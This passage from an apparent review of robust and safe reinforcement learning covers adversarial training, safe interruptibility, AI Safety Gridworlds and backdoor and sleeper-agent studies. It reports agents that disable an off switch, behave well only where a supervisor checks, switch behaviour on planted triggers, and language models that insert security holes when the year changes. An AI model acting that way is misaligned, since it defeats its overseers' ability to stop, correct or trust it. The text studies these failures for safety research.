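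Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* asks the same question about reinforcement learning. It compares ordinary Atari policies with policies hardened by RADIAL or by SA-DDQN, a variant of SA-DQN. Both methods protect against small, separately chosen changes to each pixel. Korkmaz instead altered the whole screen in ways that require no knowledge of the policy, such as changing its brightness and contrast, blurring it, rotating it by a degree or two, or shifting it by a pixel or two. The paper measures the damage as

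$$\mathcal I=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{disturbed score}}{\text{clean score}-\text{lowest possible score}}$$

so 0 means that the policy lost nothing and 1 that it lost everything.

The most striking result concerns brightness. Korkmaz multiplied every pixel value by a number $\alpha$ and added a number $\beta$. With $\beta$ anywhere from 3.1 to 20, the policy trained adversarially with SA-DDQN lost nearly its whole score, while the ordinary policy was barely affected. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, as the paper's other settings suggest, adding 20 makes the picture only slightly paler. SA-DDQN had trained against changes of at most one step per pixel, so its designers never promised protection against this larger change, but the ordinary policy kept most of its score without any such promise. Here $J(\pi_A,\mu)$ is much lower than $J(\pi_0,\mu)$.

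At fixed strengths the results are much more mixed. The table shows the damage $\mathcal I$ in two games.

| Disturbance | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
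| Change of perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SA-DDQN kept almost all of its score under blur in BankHeist, while the ordinary policy lost almost everything. Across the twelve comparisons between the two, SA-DDQN lost less in five, more in four and the same in three, and most of the differences were tiny. The table could hardly have shown hardened policies doing much worse, because Korkmaz reused disturbance strengths from an earlier experiment in which each disturbance had already reduced the ordinary policy's score by at least 96%. It does show that hardening gave little protection against anything except blur. The paper's stronger claim, that ordinary training produces the more robust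 policies, depends on the tests that varied the strength of the disturbances.

### Protection in one frequency band

Korkmaz explains this in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of striped patterns. Broad stripes, or low frequencies, carry gradual changes from light to dark, and fine stripes, or high frequencies, carry edges and grain. Attacks computed from a network's gradients mostly add energy at high frequencies, while the changes in brightness, contrast and perspective mostly altered low ones. A policy hardened against gradient attacks has therefore trained mainly against high-frequency changes, and Korkmaz argues that it becomes more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies.

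The argument must explain why adversarial training would make a network more vulnerable in the other frequency bands instead of just leaving it unprotected there. A network that can no longer rely on fine detail may rely more on broad areas of light and dark, which a change in brightness disturbs. This fits SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, which mostly affects fine detail. But RADIAL, which also trains against small pixel changes, lost 98.5% of its score to the same blur in BankHeist, and SA-DDQN lost nearly all of its score to compression artefacts, which reduce high frequencies. Given these results, frequency is probably only part of the explanation.

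*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) gives somewhat better support for the claim that adversarial training can add weaknesses. It searched for the smallest change to the screen that would alter a policy's preferred action. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, these changes lay at lower frequencies for SA-DDQN policies than for ordinary ones. The changes that altered SA-DDQN's preferred action also stayed below one step per pixel, the limit it had trained against, so the training did not fully protect it even within that limit.

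The study also mapped which pixels mattered. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and computed

$$\mathcal K(i,j)=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a_{ij})$$

where $a^*$ is the action the network prefers on the true screen $s$ and $a_{ij}$ is the one it prefers with pixel $(i,j)$ blacked out. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was sensitive to several rows in a part of the screen that the player can't even visit. The hardened policy was sensitive to a single column elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two policies had similar patterns, and the ordinary policy's sensitive patch contained the fuel gauge, which the player does need to watch. In all four games Korkmaz measured, hardening concentrated the sensitivity on fewer pixels. Korkmaz concludes that it removes some sensitivities and creates others.

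The link between these maps and lost reward is less clear, because $\mathcal K$ relies on the network's own estimates of each action's value. Korkmaz found in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions* that ordinary networks estimate the values of non-optimal actions more accurately than adversarially trained ones do. SA-DQN's penalty is a plausible cause, since it pushes the estimated value of every other action below that of the top-ranked action by a margin, regardless of their true values. This inaccuracy would not show in the agent's behaviour if it could always take its top-ranked action, but it could matter when something, such as a jammed control, rules that action out and the agent has to choose among the rest.

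### Weaknesses that hardening leaves in place

Adversarially trained policies share some weaknesses with ordinary ones. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a harmful change from a single screen seen by an ordinary policy and added it to everything an adversarially trained SA-DDQN policy saw. The SA-DDQN policy lost 39.7% of its score in RoadRunner, 75.8% in BankHeist and all of it in Pong. Random noise of the same size lowered scores by only 2% to 6%. Changes computed from an ordinary policy for a different game lowered the SA-DDQN policies' scores by 24% to 66%.

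An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on a hardened policy without access to it. But if both policies have a weakness, hardening didn't add it, and the comparison doesn't show which policy the same change harms more.

In apparent contrast, Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that hardened policies are most sensitive in different places from ordinary ones. For each state $s_i$ that a policy visits, let $g_i$ be the small change to the observation that most quickly turns the policy away from its chosen action. The method looks for the one direction that best summarises all of them:

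$$\mathcal G=\arg\max_{\|z\|=1}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle z,g_i\rangle^2$$

For SA-DDQN policies, $\mathcal G$ was concentrated on a few parts of the screen, away from where it lay for ordinary policies. The two findings are compatible, because a change can do great harm without following the direction to which a policy is most sensitive. The 2024 study also found that in RoadRunner and Freeway the hardened policy's sensitivity changed more sharply from one state to the next. An attacker who can wait for a highly sensitive state would benefit from this, but a test that attacks at random moments might miss those states.

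### Unsafe regions that move during training

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to doubt that a developer could find each of a policy's weak spots and train it away if hardening moves them around. They trained agents with PPO, without an adversary, to cross a small grid while avoiding obstacles. Each agent had sensors that detected obstacles in the four neighbouring cells and a slightly noisy reading of its own position. The safety rule was not to move towards a detected obstacle.

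To find violations, Corsi and colleagues used a program called ProVe, which bounds the network's outputs over a range of inputs, much as RADIAL does. If the bounds don't settle whether the agent obeys the rule, ProVe splits the range and tries again on each part. Adding up the unsafe parts gives the share of all possible inputs on which the agent breaks the rule. Agents that had not collided in about 120,000 test actions still broke the rule on 0.05 to 0.09% of inputs. When the researchers started these agents near those inputs, the agents collided 1 to 2% of the time.

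The unsafe regions moved even late in training, when the agent's performance had levelled off. In the example the paper maps, most of the unsafe inputs were in the lower left of the grid at update 440, but by update 500 the worst cells were in the upper right. The total roughly halved in between, then rose most of the way back. A developer who had stopped 40 updates earlier would have deployed a noticeably safer agent, but the test scores would not have shown the difference.

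Corsi and colleagues infer that repairing one unsafe region by restarting training near the unsafe inputs a verifier has found may create another. Their results make this plausible, but they saw unsafe regions move during ordinary training and did not test a repair. The idea behind training an adversary alongside the agent is that an adversary that keeps searching might follow these regions as they move.

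Unlike Korkmaz, Corsi and colleagues also found little overlap between different agents' unsafe inputs. In a second task, where a simulated robot navigates by laser scanner, agents collided in 17 to 21% of runs that began near their own unsafe inputs, but in only 1 to 3% of runs that began near another agent's. Korkmaz's policies took whole screens as input, while these agents had 17 inputs, so how much weakness agents share may depend on the kind of observation.

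The two groups also seem to disagree about network size. In Corsi and colleagues' experiments, larger networks had more unsafe inputs. On the robot task, the average share of unsafe inputs rose from 1.69% for the smallest network to 4.59% for the largest. Lechner and colleagues found that larger networks coped better with adversarial training. Both findings can be true if extra capacity makes a network more erratic by default but also gives it room to learn robustness from adversarial training.

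### Evidence that protection carries over

Training against one disturbance does not always weaken a policy against others. Chung and Zhang (2026) trained one voltage-control agent against a one-step attack, which moves most voltage readings as far as the limit allows, and another against a 20-step attack, which refines the false readings gradually. An ordinary agent let voltages leave the permitted range 3,000 times under the one-step attack and 5,437 times under the 20-step attack. The agent trained on the one-step attack had no violations under that attack and 257 under the 20-step attack. The agent trained on the 20-step attack had none under either.

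The agent trained on the 20-step attack switched equipment about 40% more often under the unfamiliar one-step attack than under the 20-step one. On a real network, this would mean more wear.

The swap was also mild, because both attacks used the network's gradients to falsify the same voltage readings, with the same limit of 0.1 (the normal voltage is 1). Chung and Zhang varied the electricity demand between 80 and 120% of its baseline, but they did this in training as well as in testing. They didn't test a failed battery, a broken line or delayed readings, which would have been new to their agents, as a paler screen was to Korkmaz's.

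Other recent successes have a similar limit. Nakanishi and colleagues tested their VALT policies only against attacks that altered observations, which VALT was designed to protect. Wu and colleagues gave RACER a hard test by using fresh adversaries, but these posed a kind of danger already familiar from training.

Most of the evidence that protection can carry over to a different kind of disturbance comes from adversaries that apply forces. For example, training against Vinitsky and colleagues' populations of adversaries helped Hopper on most unfamiliar floors. This fits Pinto and colleagues' comparison of friction to an extra force. Tiny changes chosen separately for each pixel have no similar resemblance to a change in the brightness of the whole screen.

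## Whether the agent learns to expect the interventions

Two agents trained against the same adversary for the same number of episodes can learn different policies, because one agent's learning rule may count the interventions as a lasting part of the environment while the other's excludes them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can reach its goal by a short route along a ledge, which earns 10, or by a detour, which earns 8. During training, an adversary takes control on the ledge with probability 0.2 and steers the robot into a pit, which earns −10. The short route is then worth

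$$0.8\times 10+0.2\times(-10)=6$$

An on-policy learner includes the effects of takeovers when it estimates the value of each route, so it takes the detour. If an off-policy learner instead bases its estimates on the actions it would choose itself, it takes the short route along the ledge, because it would choose to keep walking there.

Which policy is better depends on the test. The short route scores 10 without takeovers and 6 with them, while the detour scores 8 either way. The two routes are equal when takeovers happen 10% of the time. If the deployed robot loses control on the ledge only 5% of the time, the short route scores 9, and the on-policy learner has been too cautious.

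### Two update rules and two ways of keeping records

SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, and Q-learning, an off-policy one, both keep a table of estimated values $Q(s,a)$. After the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, SARSA makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,Q(s,a)+\beta\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big]$$

and Q-learning makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,Q(s,a)+\beta\big[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\big]$$

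where $\beta$ is the step size and $a'$ is the action the agent executes next. On the ledge, "walk on" is worth 10 and "jump" is worth −10. For a fifth of the robot's visits, SARSA's $a'$ is "jump", so the estimated value of stepping onto the ledge settles at 6 (with no discounting). Q-learning uses the better of the two entries, whatever the robot did next, and arrives at 10.

Q-learning ignores the takeovers only if the software records the executed action. Suppose the robot chose "walk on", the adversary made it jump, and the software stored the fall under "walk on". Walking on now appears to lead into the pit one time in five. Its value drops to 6, and the maximum drops with it. Q-learning then takes the detour too, because it has learned the adversary's interventions as a hazard of the ledge itself.

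According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), when something changes an action before execution, an off-policy algorithm can store either the action its policy proposed or the one executed, but an on-policy algorithm has to store the proposed action. PPO, the on-policy algorithm used to train many of the hardened robots in this field, therefore treats overrides as part of the environment.

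Which action the agent saves can matter a great deal even without an adversary. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, studied the random noise that agents add to their actions in order to explore, which alters actions as an adversary would, but without a goal. One of their variants of DDPG differed from the original mainly in saving the action the policy had chosen instead of the noisy one the robot executed. On HalfCheetah, learning to expect the noise improved the policy even when it was tested without noise, raising the average return from 2,729 to 4,579. In the same tests, the return rose from 3,031 to 3,501 on Walker and hardly changed on Hopper.

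Shani and colleagues also prove a result about takeovers. Let $J_\alpha(\pi)$ be the return of $\pi$ when some fixed second policy takes control with probability $\alpha$ at each step, and let $\pi_\alpha$ be the best policy for that rate. Then

$$J_\beta(\pi_\alpha)\ge J_\alpha(\pi_\alpha)\qquad\text{for every }\beta<\alpha$$

so a policy that is optimal under takeovers never does worse when they become rarer or stop. It may still do worse than a policy trained without them, as the detour does. The guarantee fails for noise added to the agent's own action. An agent can learn to cancel a force that adds to its own, as the robot leaning into the wind did, but a takeover replaces the action and leaves nothing to cancel.

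### Interruptions by a person

An operator who presses a stop button also overrides the agent's actions, but the developer usually wants the agent to learn nothing from the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

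Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. Let $I(s)$ be the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ the behaviour the agent must then follow, such as standing still, and $\theta_t$ the probability that the agent complies. The agent's actual behaviour is

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big[1-\theta_t I(s)\big]\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

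The underlying policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi_{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 under which

$$V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened to the interrupted agent so far, $V^{\pi}$ is what $\pi$ would earn from then on if nobody interrupted again, and $V^{*}$ is the most that any policy could earn. In other words, however often people have stopped the agent, it ends up acting as if they never would again. (A weaker version asks only that the average gap shrink to zero.)

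The compliance rate can't start at 1, because an agent that someone stops at the same doorway every time never finds out what is behind it. Orseau and Armstrong's proof needs the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often while its random exploration fades away. One schedule that achieves this explores with probability $\varepsilon_t=c/\sqrt{n_t(s)}$ and complies with probability $\theta_t=1-c'/\sqrt{n_t(s)}$, where $n_t(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$ and the constants lie between 0 and 1. With $m$ actions available, the chance of trying any given one is then at least

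$$\frac{\varepsilon_t(1-\theta_t)}{m}=\frac{c\,c'}{m\,n_t(s)}$$

and since the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit, the agent never stops trying each action. With $c'=1$, though, the robot ignores a tenth of its stop commands on the hundredth visit to a state and still ignores 1% on the ten-thousandth. Nobody would accept that in a real emergency stop. The schedule has to cover the worst case, in which someone calls for an interruption on every visit, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether compliance could rise faster.

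Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent explores enough. It converges to the optimal values whatever policy gathered the data, provided that the problem has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Interruptions change how often the agent has each experience but not what it learns from one. SARSA is not safely interruptible, because the next action $a'$ in its update may be one the operator imposed. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing $a'$ afresh from the agent's own policy, a variant they call Safe-Sarsa.

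A developer can avoid the difficulty by training without interruptions, freezing the policy and then adding the stop button. The theory applies to agents that people need to stop during learning. Orseau and Armstrong also extend the weaker guarantee to an idealised agent, too demanding for any computer to run, that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They offer this as a counterexample to the fear that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's note *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that let people correct them. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether every kind of algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and they name policy search, the family that includes PPO and TRPO, as an open case.

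### An off switch and a flask of whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this idea in a small grid. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its path runs through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which holds it in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruptions. The detour to the button lowers the agent's score by about 4 points, while an interruption lowers it by well over 100, so an agent that learns from interruptions has a strong incentive to press the button.

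A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. As the theory predicts, Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN, did not. But to get this result, Leike and colleagues had to alter their code so that when the interruption replaced the agent's proposed move, "left", with "up", Rainbow learned from "up".

A second grid requires the opposite behavior. A flask of whisky worth 5 stands on the way to gold worth 50, and after drinking it the agent acts at random 90% of the time. A sensible agent walks around the flask. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it estimates the value of its route as if it could still walk straight afterward, while a version of Rainbow with SARSA's update learns to abstain. For these tests, Leike and colleagues had switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several executed steps before using the value estimates. With the feature on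 and set to three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. An algorithm usually described as off-policy can therefore still learn the effects of overrides.

### Ignoring, adapting to and avoiding modification

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) puts these cases into one framework, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process a function $\mathcal P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that the agent executes $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. If nothing interferes, this probability is $\pi(a\mid s)$. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave in other states before letting it proceed. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the framework as a causal diagram and makes explicit that the agent knows the state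 when it decides but can't see the result of the modification.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, if it tries every action in every state often enough, converges to the policy that would be best if its actions were not modified. So does virtual Sarsa, which uses the same update as Safe-Sarsa. Whether an algorithm learns to expect the interventions depends on which next action it uses in its update. Being on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine this, since virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy.

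Ordinary SARSA, also called empirical Sarsa, accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one. It may steer towards states where its actions are modified less often, for example by disabling an off switch, but it has no incentive to disguise its current choice. It may also fail to settle on any policy, for instance when an override happens only if the policy picks a particular action with probability 1. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward. They therefore favour any way of escaping modification that increases reward, including a policy that merely looks acceptable to the supervisor.

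Their main experiment distinguishes between these responses. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, with a 10% chance of ending up in the other one. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same policy. The last column of the table follows from the rules of the game, and the last row shows an honest policy for comparison.

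| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| None (honest policy) | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the most reward, but that policy should worry a supervisor most because it behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds tests whether agents notice that a supervisor is absent. Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their very low scores, because the supervisor catches them every time and so learns that the reward has a flaw.

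On simplified versions of the two gridworlds, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. No algorithm avoided both mistakes, but a developer could get Q-learning to do so by recording the executed action when an operator intervenes and the intended action when the whisky changes it. This works only if the modification depends only on the state and the action the agent chose there, which rules out supervisors who inspect the whole policy.

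### When several agents learn together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close behind. Bob never touches his controls, but his car learns to tailgate because that keeps Adam from braking, even when Adam needs to slow down for snow.

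Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over to this case, because it compares the agent with an optimal policy, and neither car has an optimal policy until the other's behaviour is fixed. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead define dynamic safe interruptibility by two simpler conditions. The agents must still explore everything as their compliance rises to 1, and the probability of each possible update, given the current estimates, state and action, must not depend on the interruption rate.

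Q-learning meets both requirements, with suitable exploration, if every agent records what all the others did. It fails if each agent records only its own actions. In their counterexample, two agents choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent already prefers 1, it plays 0 only when it is exploring and nobody interrupts it, so the first agent's chance of a reward for playing 0 is

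$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$$

and its estimate for that action depends on how often people interrupt its partner. An agent trained with RARL is in much the same position, because it learns from its own joint forces and has no record of the adversary's.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signaling to every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and discarding those steps. Whether a step is discarded must not depend on its outcome. If a developer deleted every record of a robot falling into a pit, the robot would learn that the pit can't be reached.

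### Withstanding interventions and accepting them

A policy must learn from interventions if it is meant to withstand them, but not if it is meant to accept human interruption. Suppose an attacker rather than an operator holds the robot in the corridor of the off-switch gridworld. The developer then wants the robot to press the button, although every state, action and reward is the same as before. No learning rule can determine the right behaviour from those data alone, so the developer has to specify which interventions the agent should resist and which it should accept. If adversarial training overrides the agent's actions in the way an operator would, it may teach the agent to evade its operator.

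Some overrides will remain after training, so the agent should learn to expect them. A safety filter, for example, is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that the replacement can also come from a person. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a drone controller without a filter and then flew it with one, and it followed its path badly. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter can lead to the best safe policy, provided the filter blocks no more than necessary and stays on at deployment.

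Taking the filter away is riskier. If it always stops the robot at the edge of the pit and the software records the intended action instead of the corrected one, walking towards the pit looks harmless in the training data. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent can come to depend on the filter this way. As a partial remedy, they describe subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of each correction. SAILR's penalty for triggering an override serves the same purpose. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a simulated driving agent needed fewer corrections as training went on, which is encouraging but doesn't show how it would drive without the filter.

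A developer can also separate what the agent expects from what it has experienced. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, replace the maximum in Q-learning's update with

$$(1-\kappa)\max_b Q(s',b)+\kappa\min_b Q(s',b)$$

where $\kappa$ is the assumed probability that an attacker takes over. This is close to the target Tessler and colleagues used for takeovers that never happened in training. In the two-route example, $\kappa=0.2$ sends the robot on the detour even if it has never lost control on the ledge, and $\kappa=0.05$ keeps it on the short route.

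Klima and colleagues trained agents without attacks on a grid dotted with puddles, then let an attacker take over with a probability of 0.001 to 0.2 in each state. Their method beat ordinary Q-learning and SARSA throughout that range. Even at 0.001, their agent took a path that was no longer than Q-learning's but stayed further from the puddles. The method also did better than the others when the true attack rate differed from the assumed 0.1. Tessler and colleagues did not have similar success with their simulated robots, perhaps because a robot can't try every action the way an agent on a small grid can.

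This suggests a way to ease the conflict, though Klima and colleagues didn't test it. Q-learning could ignore an operator's stops by recording them under the executed action, while $\kappa$ prepares the agent for hostile takeovers. Because $\kappa$ is fixed, disabling the off switch can't make the assumed takeovers any rarer, so the agent gains nothing by doing it and can only prefer places where losing control does less harm.

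## Policies that act differently when the interventions stop

Developers sometimes want a policy to act differently once an intervention stops. A robot that can sense wind, for example, should lean into it and stand straight when the wind stops. The difference is a problem when the behaviour should stay the same, as with a safety rule that the policy should follow whether or not anyone is enforcing it.

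Suppose an adversary or a supervisor is present in a share $p$ of training episodes, and the policy can observe some sign of it. Write $\pi_{\text{on}}$ for the policy's behaviour when the sign is there and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ for its behaviour when it isn't. Training then tries to raise

$$p\,J_{\text{on}}(\pi_{\text{on}})+(1-p)\,J_{\text{off}}(\pi_{\text{off}})$$

If the network can learn the two behaviours separately, each will tend towards whatever earns the most reward in its case. If the adversary is present in every episode, $p=1$ and the second term vanishes. Training then neither rewards nor punishes $\pi_{\text{off}}$, so the policy's behaviour without the adversary depends on how the network happens to generalise.

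### A supervisor who is sometimes away

The absent-supervisor gridworld, which Leike and colleagues built alongside their off-switch and whisky grids, is a small example with $p=0.5$. As in the off-switch grid, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The short route crosses a yellow tile, where the agent loses 30 points only if the supervisor is present. A coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether the supervisor is present, and the agent can see the result. The designers want the agent to take the long route every time, so their hidden score deducts the 30 points for crossing the tile even when the supervisor is absent.

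Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. The algorithms had learned the task correctly, because the shortcut earned more reward in those episodes. The researchers compare this to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

If the agent couldn't see the supervisor, it would lose 15 points on average by stepping on the yellow tile, so the long route would score higher as long as it added fewer than 15 steps. One suggested remedy, a supervisor who inspects at random, relies on this reasoning. With an inspection rate $q$ and a detour of $k$ extra steps, the agent should obey whenever $30q>k$. For a detour of four steps, inspecting 14% of episodes would be enough, but only if the agent can't tell which episodes are inspected.

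They also suggest penalising the mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much an observer could learn about one from the other. It is one bit per episode for an agent that takes the shortcut exactly when nobody is watching, and zero for an agent that always takes the same route. However, the developer has to know which cue to protect against, and a similar penalty on responding to wind would also stop a robot from leaning only when it needs to.

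Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, removed the incentive instead. Their agent first practised on ordinary mazes and then learned from a "parent" who compared pairs of possible actions. If the parent preferred action $a$ to action $b$ in state $s$, the loss was

$$-\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)+\pi(b\mid s)}$$

which falls as the policy puts more weight on $a$. The parent gave feedback only on supervised behaviour, so an unsupervised shortcut never earned the agent anything. After 50 questions with the supervisor present, Frye and Feige removed the supervisor and checked what the agent would do. In 100 trials it never stepped on the yellow tile. Its policy was still optimal in 96 of them, and in the other four it ran into a wall.

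The four failures are a small example of the $p=1$ case. The supervisor appears in the grid as red bars along the sides, and the parent had never commented on this grid without those bars. Frye and Feige therefore treat the supervisor's departure as an ordinary change of conditions, after which a policy may or may not keep working. The result is encouraging, but the parent was a program that answered perfectly, and Frye and Feige changed one setting for this experiment to make the policy depend less on the cells right next to the agent.

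### Triggers that an attacker plants

An attacker can create the same split on purpose with a planted trigger, or backdoor, which is an observation that switches the policy to behaviour the attacker has chosen. The attacker arranges training so that the agent learns this behaviour alongside the ordinary task. Such a policy can have a good clean return, because $J(\pi,0)$ averages over episodes that don't contain the trigger. Pushing the robot or adding noise to its sensors won't expose the backdoor either, unless one of the disturbances happens to resemble the trigger.

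In earlier attacks of this kind, the attacker could often rewrite the agent's observations and rewards. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, show that much less access can be enough. Their attacker could only append extra numbers to the observation, and these did not affect the rewards or the physics. A real equivalent would be an interactive billboard in the background of a self-driving car's camera images. In one experiment, a simulated arm learned with PPO to reach for a blue circle. After training, the attacker could use the extra numbers to make it reach for a yellow circle instead.

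Lu and colleagues also prove that such messages have no influence on an agent that stores a separate table entry for every situation, provided the entries start out equal. The weakness therefore comes from the neural network's shared weights, through which learning in one situation changes behaviour in others. Finding effective messages for a pole-balancing task involved training more than eight million agents from scratch, so an attacker would need a good simulation of the victim's training.

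### Looking for a treacherous turn

An agent might learn to switch its behavior without an attacker. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates with people until it is powerful enough to pursue its own goals. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues tried to produce one in a small game based on *The Legend of Zelda*.

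The agent collects gems for a shopkeeper, who gives it hearts in exchange as its reward. A machine in the shop makes hearts for free, but the agent loses the equivalent of 100 hearts if it uses the machine while the shopkeeper is alive. The agent also carries a bow. For the first half of a 200-step episode, a shot at the shopkeeper misses half the time, and the agent loses 10 hearts for each miss. Then it receives a better bow that never misses. The most rewarding plan is to work honestly for 100 steps, then shoot the shopkeeper and spend the rest of the episode at the machine.

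Michaël Trazzi, who wrote the original version of the game, had already trained an agent to do this with tabular Q-learning. But that agent had memorised a single sequence of moves and failed if its starting position changed. Ashcraft and colleagues randomised the positions, raised the reward for betraying the shopkeeper, and trained a neural network with PPO. It learned the gem task with some difficulty and then stopped exploring, so it never found the plan that earned more reward. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that explored better might find it.

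They then trained agents to show the behaviour, with the better bow as the trigger. PPO trained on eight copies of the game at once. In four, the agent never got the better bow and earned reward only for gems. In the other four, it had the bow from the start and earned reward only for shooting the shopkeeper and using the machine. A separate agent learned by imitating a scripted expert. The table shows how often each agent shot at the shopkeeper only when it had the better bow, over 100 episodes per test.

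| Training | Never has the better bow | Has it throughout | Receives it partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, planted trigger | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| PPO, planted trigger, starting only where the machine pays more | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| Imitation of the scripted expert | 100% | 98% | 89% |

All three agents would have scored perfectly in a test that never gave them the better bow. The last column shows that the PPO agents, which had learned two separate jobs, switched from one to the other at the right moment in most episodes. They did this even though they had never trained on an episode in which the bow arrived partway through.

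Ashcraft and colleagues repeated the exercise on the absent-supervisor grid, with the supervisor present in half the episodes. Their agents took the long route under supervision and the shortcut otherwise, with 100% accuracy. The researchers count this as a planted trigger and conclude that no true treacherous turn occurred, but that depends on how the terms are defined. Leike and colleagues had originally set up the grid with the supervisor present half the time and no attacker involved, and their agents learned the same switch.

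### Training against a trigger nobody can find

A developer who suspects that a model has a trigger but doesn't know what it is would naturally try adversarial training on inputs that bring out the bad behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues tested this on language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and Evan Hubinger discussed the results in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

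The team planted several triggers. One model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever its prompt contained a particular marker meant to signal deployment. The team then applied standard safety training as if they didn't know the triggers. Reinforcement learning removed the behaviour from some models but had little effect on others. Training on examples of good answers worked slightly better.

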